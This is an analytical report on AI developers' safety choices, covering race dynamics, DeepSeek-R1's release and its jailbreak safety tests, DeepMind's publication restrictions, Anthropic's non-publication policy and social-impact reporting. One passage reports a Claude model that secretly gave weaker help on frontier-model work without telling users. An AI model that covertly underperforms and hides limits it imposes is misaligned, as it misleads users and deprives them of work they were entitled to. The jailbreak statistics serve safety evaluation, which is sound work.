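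The case for staying ahead holds only if the company is safer than its rivals, and by enough to offset any speed it adds to the race. If two competitors each believe they are the more careful one, at least one of them is wrong. Employees are poorly placed to make the comparison because they know their own company's safeguards far better than its rivals'.

Anybody can also say "someone else will" without having examined the argument, so the phrase alone is about as informative as ICML's stock sentence. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* complains that people concerned about AI safety have usually dismissed the idea of slowing down and then avoided the topic. A team that had weighed the matter could say which rival it had in mind, how far behind that rival was, and what the team would do if the rival stopped.

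### When everyone uses the argument

Ten laboratories might each be willing to withhold a dangerous result if the other nine did too. But if each expects the others to publish, all ten will publish, and their predictions will come true only because they all acted on them.

Axios described the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing for himself, argues that this comparison may make the situation look harder than it is. He compares the race to a stag hunt, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race only if the other races.

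His example concerns two countries that could build an AI far more capable than people. If your country builds it first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction. If the rival does, the chance is 60%, and the rival will lead the world if people survive. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%, and influence ends up between those two outcomes. If the rival is rushing, you have a strong reason to rush as well. If it is not, rushing would raise the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, and a better position in the world may not be worth that.

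To see how much depends on what each side expects, put values on the outcomes. Say that a world your country leads is worth 100, a shared one 80, one the rival leads 60, and extinction 0. If both rush, let each have an even chance of being first. These values are invented, and the results are your country's expected scores:

| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You rush | 37 | 50 |
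| You hold back | 24 | 72 |

If the rival sees the game the same way, with the roles reversed, two outcomes are stable: both countries rush and score 37, or both hold back and score 72. Rushing is the better bet only if a country thinks its rival is more than about 63% likely to rush.

A small change to the example brings the prisoner's dilemma back. Suppose that going slowly reduces the risk of extinction only to 45%, perhaps because extra time does little to make the technology safe. Holding back together is then worth 44 to each side, less than the 50 a side would get by rushing alone. Each side now rushes whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 37. So part of the dispute about racing is about how much safety research could achieve with more time.

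Carlsmith adds that real players may fit neither game. A government that does not believe in the danger will rush regardless and would refuse to join an agreement. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argued for racing in September: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). If he is right about China, the argument holds for the United States. But Chinese officials who heard him would have reason to say the same about the Americans, and then both sides would be right about each other. One of the letter's signers, a software engineer at Google, thought instead that China had shown a desire to collaborate on safety. Carlsmith argues that such predictions can be self-fulfilling, because announcing that the other side will never stop makes it less likely to stop.

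### What coordination would change

In the stag hunt, each side will hold back without being forced if it has enough evidence that the other is doing the same. Experts whom Nolan cites say this is why the laboratories want neutral, government-backed arrangements that could verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to every company at once. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement also has to make racing less attractive. With the altered figures, a penalty of more than 6 points for racing would make holding back the better choice as long as the rival also held back. The penalty would have to exceed 13 points to make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.

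The open letter was a small step of this kind. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. With common knowledge, each person knows that others are worried, and knows that the others know it. The junior researcher with the face-swapping algorithm did not have this. Colleagues may have shared the concern, but as long as nobody spoke, each had reason to think they were alone.

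Rules that cover everyone also have drawbacks. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about national regulation of companies, but less so about international agreements, which have no world government to enforce them. He also worries that an agreement could concentrate control over AI in a few hands or let authoritarian states gain ground. A Google researcher who signed the letter warned that pacing AI without proper care "could do more harm than good", and another listed antitrust law among the obstacles to cooperation.

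A company that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead to work on safety without waiting for an agreement, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" danger level in the company's own safety rules. OpenAI released Astra in early September and at first limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company was preparing to go public, so even a few weeks' delay may have been expensive.

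The episode shows that a company can delay a product on its own, but delaying a product is easier than slowing research. On 28 August, before Astra was released, OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model. It was also rewriting the safety rules that had prompted the delay.

Competition makes it difficult to judge what a company wants. A company that would gladly slow down if its rivals did and one that would never slow down will both keep going for now, and they may publish the same warnings. They should respond differently to a proposed rule that would bind all competitors, because only the first has a reason to welcome it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills that would require outside audits in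 Massachusetts and other states.

OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. A company can also oppose a bill because the bill is badly written, or because a state law would not reach competitors in China. But an audit required of every American laboratory would not put OpenAI behind the others, so fear of losing the race to them cannot explain its opposition.

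## DeepSeek-R1: from preprint to peer-reviewed paper, 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model called R1 with open weights and a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In September *Nature* published a peer-reviewed revision of the paper with a long safety report. In one of DeepSeek's tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 86% of questions worded to get round its safety training. Anyone could have been running the model for almost eight months before *Nature* published this result.

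### What R1 showed

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out its working before it answers. Developers can teach a model to do this by showing it solutions that people have written. DeepSeek's team found that a model can also learn it by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning.

They started with a base model that had learned to predict text, and gave it problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. As *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* explains, simple rules rewarded the model for a correct answer in the right format and for showing its working. The model wrote a group of answers to each question, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

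advantage = (reward for this answer − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and the four correct ones earn 1 point each while the others earn nothing. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

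Nobody showed R1-Zero, the team's first model, how to check its work, but during training it began to use words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" five to seven times as often. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition for high-school students. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9.3%. R1, which had further training, reached 79.8%, about level with OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

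The team also trained six smaller models on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that R1 had worked through, and released those models too. So in January DeepSeek published a method, a result, several sets of weights and test scores together. The team later estimated that the training cost $294,000 in rented computing, on top of the cost of the base model. Other companies could therefore afford to repeat it.

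### Harm in the two versions

The January preprint did describe one precaution. After the reasoning training, DeepSeek put R1 through a final round of reinforcement learning that was partly meant to make it more helpful and less harmful. The commentary *On DeepSeek's r1* pointed out at the time that this round did not cover honesty. Someone at DeepSeek had therefore noticed before the release that R1 might produce harmful text, and the company had changed the training to address this. This is only weak evidence of concern for society, because any company with a public chatbot has a commercial reason to prevent embarrassing output.

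DeepSeek submitted the paper to *Nature* on 14 February, about three weeks after posting the preprint, and eight reviewers examined it over several rounds, according to *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025). Leading AI companies usually publish technical reports without peer review. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team responded to the reviewers' comments by toning down language that made the model sound human and clarifying technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety.

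The revised preprint has a two-paragraph "Ethics and Safety Statement" in which the team names two dangers. Users may trick R1 into producing dangerous content such as plans for making explosives, and its better reasoning could make those plans more workable. Anyone can also train a public model further and so weaken its protections. Both points are specific, since the first concerns the reasoning ability that the paper announces and the second applies to open weights in particular. But the team does not compare these dangers with the benefits of release, or explain in the statement why DeepSeek made the weights public. The statement is therefore good evidence that the team noticed the dangers, but not that it weighed them.

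### What the safety tests found

The full safety report takes up about eleven pages of the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* paper. Most of its results depend on whether R1 is used with a filter. In DeepSeek's own chat service, a program checks each question against a list of keywords. If one matches, the program sends the question and R1's answer to another DeepSeek model, V3, to be checked against eleven safety standards. The service can withdraw the answer if V3 finds a violation. If a question contains none of the listed words, V3 never checks it. People who download R1 get no filter unless they build one.

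The team wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 subjects, from drugs to academic ethics, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. They then combined questions from this set with jailbreaks (instructions designed to bypass a model's safety training) from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o judged the answers, and its judgments matched human judgments in more than 95% of the sampled cases.

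| System | Unsafe answers, asked directly | Unsafe answers, with a jailbreak | Refusals, with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without the filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 without the filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (open weights) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
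| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

With a jailbreak, the downloadable model gave unsafe answers about 20 times as often as the filtered service. V3 comes from the same base model and was also tested without a filter, so R1's much higher rate is probably due at least in part to its later training.

In the ethics statement, the team calls R1's built-in safety "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions and for a test in 50 languages, where R1 without the filter scored 74.2% and GPT-4o 75.2%, but it is not true of jailbreaks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to R1 because GPT-4o's results include whatever filters OpenAI adds, though a criminal choosing between the two would face the same difference.

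The team also writes that R1 handles questions about illegal behaviour "exceptionally well". With the filter, 6.6% of its answers to these questions were unsafe. Without the filter, 28.9% were unsafe, the highest share of any system tested.

On six public safety tests, R1 averaged 95.0% with the filter, a little above GPT-4o and o1, and 85.9% without it, below all the other models. The whole difference comes from HarmBench, where R1's score fell from 89.3% to 35.0% without the filter. The team attributes R1's poor results there to questions about intellectual property. For example, R1 would write out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" when asked. An "unsafe" answer may therefore be a song lyric, and the percentages do not measure how much R1 would help someone build a bomb. When the team hid R1's reasoning and scored only the final answers, the unfiltered HarmBench score rose to 58.0%,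 which suggests that the reasoning often contained unsafe material that the final answer did not.

DeepSeek deserves some credit for publishing the 85.9% jailbreak figure, which a company interested only in good publicity would have had strong reason to leave out. The team also published the instructions it gives V3 for reviewing answers, and advised developers who use R1 to build a similar filter. However, it reported no test of how easily further training removes R1's protections, although it had named that danger.

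### Before or after the release

All these comparisons include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so DeepSeek cannot have made them before it released R1. DeepSeek took most of the public test results from a Stanford University website in April, two months after submitting the paper, so it must have finished that part of the report during the review. Stanford (2025) has files from one of its R1 tests that are dated 13 February, after the weights became public.

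A safety report written at this stage shows that the team was able to assess the risks, but not that it did so in January. If a journal's reviewers ask about safety, a company will add a section whether it had agonised over the release or never discussed it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 95% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones would do so. An outsider who began with a 30% chance that the company had weighed the consequences should then move only to 31%. If the same report had come out with the weights, and 40% of careful companies but only 10% of careless ones published such reports unasked, the estimate would rise to 63%. The two estimates differ only because of when the report appears and whether anyone had to ask for it.

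DeepSeek may well have assessed R1 privately before the release. The team says it built its set of 1,120 questions to monitor the model's safety, which sounds like routine practice, and it could have tested R1 on them in January and added competitors' models later. tech360.tv also reports that DeepSeek had previously evaluated "frontier risks", the most serious dangers of the most advanced models, but it gives no date, so an outsider cannot count that evaluation as evidence of care before the release.

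DeepSeek could have run all six of the public safety tests on R1 before releasing it, since other researchers had published them between 2022 and 2024. If DeepSeek didn't test R1 for jailbreaks, it missed a weakness it could easily have found. If it did, it released the model knowing roughly how weak the protections were, perhaps because it judged that R1 would add little to what criminals could already do. That judgement might have been right, but outsiders would need a record of it to check.

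The timing also limited what the assessment could change. OpenAI did much of its research on GPT-2 while it still had larger versions to withhold. DeepSeek had already released R1 by the time *Nature* published the safety report, so the company could still advise developers to add a filter but could no longer withhold the model.

The filter on DeepSeek's own service doesn't settle whether the developers weighed the consequences either, even if it ran from the first day. One of its eleven standards requires answers to comply with local policies and laws, and another forbids teaching people how to get around network restrictions. *R1dacted* (2025), a study by researchers in the United States, collected a large set of questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China and censored by R1. A company could build such a filter to protect the public, to satisfy a government, or both.

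DeepSeek voluntarily submitted R1 to *Nature*. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports that AI companies rarely let outside scientists examine their models in this way. Zhu Xiaohu, who founded the Center for Safe AGI in Shanghai, expects other companies to treat the paper as a template. Companies that did so would gain prestige as well as scrutiny, so imitation alone would not prove they were worried about their models' effects.

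DeepSeek still withheld some information after its paper was peer-reviewed. In December 2025, the *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, a scorecard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, found that the company had not named the program it uses to collect web pages. DeepSeek also scored zero for disclosing whether and how it trains on user data. Neither item concerns misuse. For DeepSeek's later models, a safety report released on the same day as the weights would be better evidence of forethought than another one written during peer review.

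### The argument over open weights

People who favour open weights would deny that releasing R1 was careless. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the *Nature* paper, said that unless companies publicly share much of how they build these systems, it becomes "very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks or not". Outsiders soon began such evaluations. In February 2025, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, reported significant safety problems in DeepSeek's models. They work for China Unicom, a telecommunications company with no obvious interest in embarrassing DeepSeek.

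Some of this scrutiny would have been possible without the weights, since Stanford ran the same safety tests on Claude and GPT-4o, whose weights are private. But outsiders need the weights to learn how a model behaves without its owner's filter or after further training, and R1's worst results came from tests without the filter.

Supporters also want more people to benefit. DeepSeek's team argues that large models need so much computing power that poorer communities can't use them, and that small models trained on R1's output help remove this barrier. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for R1, and still beat GPT-4o on the mathematics tests.

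Another argument for releasing weights is political. If only a few companies hold the strongest models, those companies decide who may use them, at what price, and which subjects the models will discuss. R1, for example, is censored on some political subjects. Someone who can use it only through DeepSeek's service has to accept the company's rules, while someone with the weights can try to train the refusals out.

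Opponents would point out that the same freedom lets a criminal retrain the model so that it no longer refuses to help with explosives. DeepSeek's team concedes much of this, writing that open models face more severe jailbreak problems than closed ones because copies that people run themselves lack a filter. The team advises developers to add one, but this works only for developers who want to be safe.

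The release is also permanent. DeepSeek can publish a safer R1, and honest developers may switch to it, but anyone can keep using the old version. Even if every copy of R1 disappeared, the smaller models and the published method would remain. Outside scrutiny therefore protects people much better from accidents than from deliberate misuse.

Much of the disagreement is about how much R1 added to what an attacker could already do. Qwen2.5 was already available with open weights, and with a jailbreak it gave unsafe answers 29.7% of the time. Releasing R1 did little harm if its unsafe answers were mostly lyrics and information that anyone could find online. But if its reasoning makes dangerous plans more workable, as DeepSeek's team warns, the release gave attackers something that Qwen2.5 could not. None of the published tests measured this, which would require comparing how far people get with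 a dangerous task using R1 and using what they had before.

DeepSeek could also have offered R1 only through its own service for a few weeks, tested it for jailbreaks, and then decided whether to release the weights. Supporters of openness would have lost little by waiting, though DeepSeek might have received less credit for being early.

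## Google DeepMind's limits on publication, 2025

Delaying R1 for a few weeks of testing would have suggested care on DeepSeek's part, but companies also hold research back for reasons unrelated to its effects on society. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, was delaying some of its scientists' papers and blocking others. The scientists said the aim was to protect the company's lead over its rivals.

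### The scientists' account and DeepMind's reply

The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Authors needed several approvals, and "strategic" papers on generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) could face a six-month embargo. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that three former scientists said the company was reluctant to release work that might help competitors or make Gemini, its family of language models, look weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4.

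Google had reason to worry about helping competitors. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the network design that OpenAI later used to build ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's success surprised Google. Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current DeepMind researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

The scientists also said that DeepMind had blocked two papers, one that compared Gemini unfavourably with GPT-4 and another that revealed a weakness in ChatGPT. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind sometimes blocked papers on flaws in other companies' systems to avoid appearing "hostile".

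Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides* gives the fullest summary of DeepMind's replies. The company said it follows a responsible disclosure policy, which gives affected companies time to fix security flaws before the public hears of them. It said the new process tells researchers early which work they will be able to publish, so that they don't waste effort. It also said it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

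Good evidence supports the last point. Google DeepMind's *Publications* page lists 268 papers and calls them a selection. One of them, from March 2025, is about a version of Gemini, so the company did not suppress everything on its main product. In the same week as the Financial Times story, DeepMind also published a 145-page paper on the safety of future AI systems. Its authors think such systems could do severe harm, according to Fortune (2025). But the scientists had not complained that DeepMind publishes too little overall, and a laboratory can publish hundreds of papers a year while withholding the few that would matter most to its rivals or critics.

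Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on the same seven interviews, so the repetition adds no evidence. Nicholas Carlini, a well-known security researcher who left DeepMind a month before the story appeared, gave a separate account under his own name. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult", and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He chose not to describe particular disputes, so he does not confirm the embargo or the blocked papers. His account does show that a published paper can be misleading about a company's openness, since readers of his work on security flaws might have credited DeepMind with a willingness to publish it.

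### One silence, several motives

An embargo looks like the fullest form of consideration. Somebody at the company notices that publishing a paper would have consequences, weighs them, and changes the date or cancels the paper. The consequences may all be for the company, however. At least three motives could lead a laboratory to withhold a paper:

| Motive | What the laboratory would withhold | When it would publish |
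|---|---|---|
| Commercial secrecy | Methods that rivals could copy | Once rivals have caught up or the method is out of date |
| Reputation | Results that embarrass the company or start a quarrel | Possibly never |
| Social caution | Methods or flaws that people could misuse | Once a defence is ready |

Reading the withheld papers would sometimes show which of these reasons applied. Social caution is an unlikely reason for blocking a finding that Gemini is worse than GPT-4, because that finding endangers nobody. The ChatGPT paper is harder to classify. DeepMind's disclosure policy would explain a delay until OpenAI had fixed the flaw, but not a permanent block. The scientists' explanation, that publishing might seem hostile, would fit either.

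For most capability advances, even reading the paper would not show why the company withheld it. A cheaper way to train a language model is valuable to competitors, but it may also help criminals or speed up a race that the laboratory considers dangerous, and any of these worries would lead a company to hold the paper back. The six-month embargo is weak evidence of a commercial motive, since it suits a trade secret that loses its value at a predictable rate, whereas a defence against misuse could take a week or several years. But a fixed period is also easier to administer, which may be why the company chose one.

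Google DeepMind (2025) says that its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews ethics and safety assessments and puts safeguards in place. The council may have influenced some decisions about papers. But the scientists' complaints were about competition and image, and in its reported replies, DeepMind mentioned public safety only in connection with security flaws.

None of this makes commercial secrecy improper. Google pays for the research, and few people would expect a drug company or a car maker to give its best methods to competitors. Secrecy might even benefit the public if rivals build dangerous systems more slowly without Google's ideas, but that would not show that anyone at Google had considered this benefit.

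### What silence costs researchers and the public

Scientists need publications to get their next job, because other employers cannot judge work they have not seen. One told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer". The embargo does more harm in a fast-moving field. If a team can take a project from start to finished paper in three months, as one professor told Do and colleagues, a rival could complete the same work in half the time the embargo lasts. DeepMind also imposed noncompete clauses that could keep some staff out of the industry for up to a year after they left, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). Google defended the clauses as standard.

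In mid-2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two, according to figures from the data company Zeki reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. It also coincided with low morale and very large pay offers from competitors, which current and former staff gave as reasons too. The most popular destination was Anthropic, which took a quarter of those who left in the past year even though it has a stated policy of not publishing much of its own research, so a general wish to publish cannot explain most of the departures. The kind of research mattered to Carlini, who expected Anthropic to let him publish work on safety and security but acknowledged that he had received special assurances that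 others might not get.

If the people who care most about open research leave, fewer of those who remain will argue for publishing an awkward result.

The public loses information that it could not easily get elsewhere. In 2022 DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to Sifted, so other researchers rely heavily on what it chooses to share. Selective publication can also mislead them. Suppose DeepMind's scientists make 20 comparisons between Gemini and a rival model, and each model wins ten. If the company blocks eight of the ten that Gemini lost, readers will see Gemini win 83% of the published comparisons instead of half, even if every published paper is accurate.

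The reported embargo covered strategic work on generative AI. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, went further than this evidence when she told The Next Web that DeepMind might no longer release something as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. At about the same time, DeepMind released TxGemma, a set of open models for drug discovery, according to TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*. Concern about scrutiny of Gemini itself is better founded. In August 2025 British lawmakers accused DeepMind of a breach of trust over its late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Fortune (2025), their letter asked Google to publish such reports on a set timetable.

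Employees could in principle tell the public what a withheld paper contained or why the company withheld it, but many DeepMind staff in London have signed agreements not to disparage the company. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, cited a Washington Post report that dozens of employees had joined a discussion about these agreements. One said that even if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new ones, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The older contracts remained in dispute. A clause can keep people quiet even if nobody enforces it, so a lack of public complaints does not show that employees have none.

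### Anthropic's stated reason

Other companies have also stopped sharing research they might once have published, which slows the exchange of ideas, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it generally does not publish its capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It defines this research as work that makes AI systems better at any sort of task, and gives more efficient language models and improved reinforcement learning as examples. The training method in DeepSeek's R1 paper would fit both examples.

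Anyone can give such a reason, and it would be convenient for a company with ordinary trade secrets. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the essay, Matuschak objected that it never discusses the incentives of the company, its founders or its funders, all of whom stand to gain from going faster. A stated reason is still useful because it leads to predictions. A company that only wants to protect its methods will hide them and sell the resulting model as soon as it can. One that wants to avoid speeding up the field should also hesitate to release or demonstrate a model that would spur its rivals.

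Anthropic's early conduct fits the second prediction. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In the meantime, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and won most of the attention. Waiting put Anthropic at a disadvantage, which makes its stated reason more credible, though only Anthropic knows whether Claude was ready to sell any earlier.

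It is less clear how much of the policy Anthropic still follows. The essay was still online in July 2026, and Anthropic seems not to have repeated or withdrawn the promise. Carlini described a similar practice in 2025 but gave a different reason. As he understood it, people at Anthropic think that training the best models and designing products "isn't research, and so it's not published", and that safety should not be a competitive advantage. Google could likewise say that its work on Gemini isn't research and so isn't published.

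Anthropic's current publications are mostly consistent with the policy. The company issues a system card with each model and, since 2026, has also published risk reports. In the first of these, Anthropic said it expected to produce one every three to six months. These documents discuss what the models can do and how dangerous they might be, without showing competitors how to build them. The essay also allowed for a middle category of "alignment capabilities", methods for making models more helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic does publish these, and admits they are often commercially valuable. Someone at the company has to decide whether each paper can be published, and outsiders never see the ones it withholds.

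But Anthropic sells models that compete with the best in the world, which puts pressure on rivals whether or not it explains how it made them. It has also published mathematical results from models it has not released. This does not break its policy, because in the 2023 essay it promised only to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating new capabilities, but it does weaken the explanation that Anthropic keeps its methods secret to slow the field.

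The same doubt about motives came up in June 2026 over Claude Fable 5. According to the system card, the model would detect requests for help in developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. This could slow a dangerous race, but it could equally hamper Anthropic's competitors. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* calls it a "competitive-use" safeguard. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible, as Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. Users can now see when the model is giving less effective help, but they still can't tell why Anthropic designed it to do so.

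### What would separate the motives

Outsiders usually don't know that a withheld paper exists. If a former employee reveals one, outsiders learn that somebody with authority saw a disadvantage in publishing it, but not who would have been disadvantaged.

Suppose companies withheld 100 papers, 60 to keep secrets from rivals, 20 to protect their reputations, and 20 to protect the public. These figures are invented, and real decisions often have several motives. Someone who knows only that a company withheld one of these papers should put the chance that it did so to protect the public at 20%.

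Suppose the company then says that it acted for safety. If companies would say so about 18 of the 20 papers they withheld to protect the public, and about 40 of the other 80, the chance that this paper was withheld to protect the public rises only from 20% to 31% (18 in 58). A vague reason such as "responsible development" would raise it even less. Other people can later check a specific reason, such as a flaw that a named kind of software still contains.

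A review date helps because it commits the company to reconsidering whether to publish. If the company says it will publish once a flaw is fixed, but still withholds the paper after the fix, its safety explanation looks doubtful. DeepMind's six-month embargo has a date but no publicly known condition for publication. OpenAI did better with GPT-2 in 2019, when it named the harms it feared, promised to discuss its strategy again in six months, and reported what it had found.

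A named outside reader would help most. The reader could examine the paper in confidence, so competitors would not learn the company's secrets, and then say publicly whether the danger was real. Suppose readers would confirm a serious danger in 12 of the 20 papers withheld for safety and in 4 of the others. If a reader confirmed a danger, the chance that the paper was withheld out of social caution would then be 12 in 16, or 75%. It would not reach 100%, because a paper can be both dangerous and commercially valuable. The reader also has to be free to disagree with the company in public, or outsiders will learn as little as they did from Salesforce's confidential answers about CTRL.

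Anthropic used outside reviewers for its delayed cryptography papers in 2026, and a public register of withheld work could make such checks routine. A much simpler check would have been enough for the blocked ChatGPT paper. DeepMind could have said when it told OpenAI about the flaw, and OpenAI could have confirmed the date.

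## What companies report about social impact when they release models

Companies usually publish a system card or similar report when they release a model. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 release reports and 183 later sources from 0 to 3 on how much they reveal about social impact. Developers' own reporting averaged 0.72, which is below the score for a vague mention without details (1).

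### How the scoring works

The researchers looked for seven kinds of social impact, which they took from a 2023 scheme by Irene Solaiman and others. Solaiman had earlier led OpenAI's report on the staged release of GPT-2. A report received a separate score for each kind:

- 0 if it contained nothing on the subject
- 1 for a general remark, such as that the model can show bias
- 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, such as a score on a named bias test
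- 3 for enough detail to understand the result and its context

For environmental and financial costs, the researchers adjusted the criteria so that figures on hardware or resource use could count.

A high score doesn't mean the model did well, since a company could earn a 3 by carefully explaining that its model is badly biased. The researchers also didn't judge whether the tests were sound.

The table compares companies' release reports with later outside evaluations of models from North American developers, who attracted most of the outside attention.

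| Kind of social impact | Average in company release reports | Average in outside evaluations (number) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as toxic language | 0.95 | 2.8 (798) |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.74 | 2.8 (267) |
| Worse performance for some groups | 0.68 | 3.0 (227) |
| Environmental costs | 0.57 | 2.5 (86) |
| Financial costs | 0.51 | 1.0 (100) |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 2.5 (88) |
| Work of data labellers and content moderators | 0.12 | none |

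Across all developers, outside evaluations averaged 2.62. In a regression that accounted for differences between developers, countries and years, the odds of a higher score for bias were about 41 times lower for a developer's own reporting than for an outside evaluation (log-odds ratio −3.71). The gap was smallest for financial costs, where the odds were about 9 times lower.

Part of this gap arises because the team found the outside evaluations by searching for peer-reviewed papers on each subject, so a paper about bias was almost certain to score well on bias. A company's report scored 0 on every subject it skipped. The comparison shows where a reader can find details but is a poor measure of who cares more about social impact.

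The scores of individual companies are also easy to misread. Meta averaged 1.18, Google 1.17, DeepSeek 0.77, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. The seven categories do not include biological weapons or cyberattacks, which fill much of Anthropic's reports. Reuel and colleagues read some evaluations that companies ran with outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute, but left them out of the scores because most concerned such dangers. If a company moved its staff from testing for bias to testing whether its models help with bioweapons, its score would fall, even if it thought about consequences as much as before.

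The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the Stanford project behind DeepSeek's scorecard, covers more subjects in less detail. Its May 2024 edition checked 14 models against 100 indicators, ranging from how developers build a model to how people use it, and also found uneven reporting. According to Reuel and colleagues, the Index covered risk only in general terms, for example by checking whether a developer had evaluated unintentional harm. Such a score doesn't show whether the developer tested for bias, privacy or something else.

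### A decline, clearest for the environment

Reuel and colleagues found that reporting on bias and the environment had declined. Combining their quarterly averages, weighted by the number of models, gives these yearly figures:

| Year of release | Models | Bias | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.77 | 1.59 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

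Environmental reporting has fallen by a large amount, and reporting on bias has fallen by less. The decline in bias reporting is also less certain, because its average for the last quarter was 1.09, the highest since early 2023. However, only 11 models came out in that quarter.

Averages can also fall when new developers who report little enter the market, so it helps to follow one company over time. Meta scored 3 on bias for three models in 2022 and 2023. Its next model, Llama 3, scored 1, the two after that scored 0, and Llama 4 scored 1. Meta kept reporting its environmental impact in detail over the same years, and Llama 4 scored 3 in that category. Google's environmental score fell from 3 for GLaM, a language model from 2021, to 0 for each of the four main Gemini models in the study, though Gemini 2.5 scored 3 on privacy.

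Meta's figures suggest that a large company can still measure the environmental impact of its models if it wants to. Technical difficulty is therefore a weak explanation for why Google did not report Gemini's impact, unless that impact is much harder to measure than Llama's.

### Why developers leave things out

In September 2025 the researchers interviewed a small number of people from for-profit and non-profit developers for about half an hour each. The interviewees were anonymous and cannot represent the industry, but several were frank about why developers leave information out of their reports.

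One employee of a for-profit developer said that developers consider bias "to a reasonable extent", but that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". The same employee said that companies often run evaluations only if the results help sell the product, affect business figures or satisfy a regulator. Another employee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies "just don't report anything" if they are afraid of looking bad.

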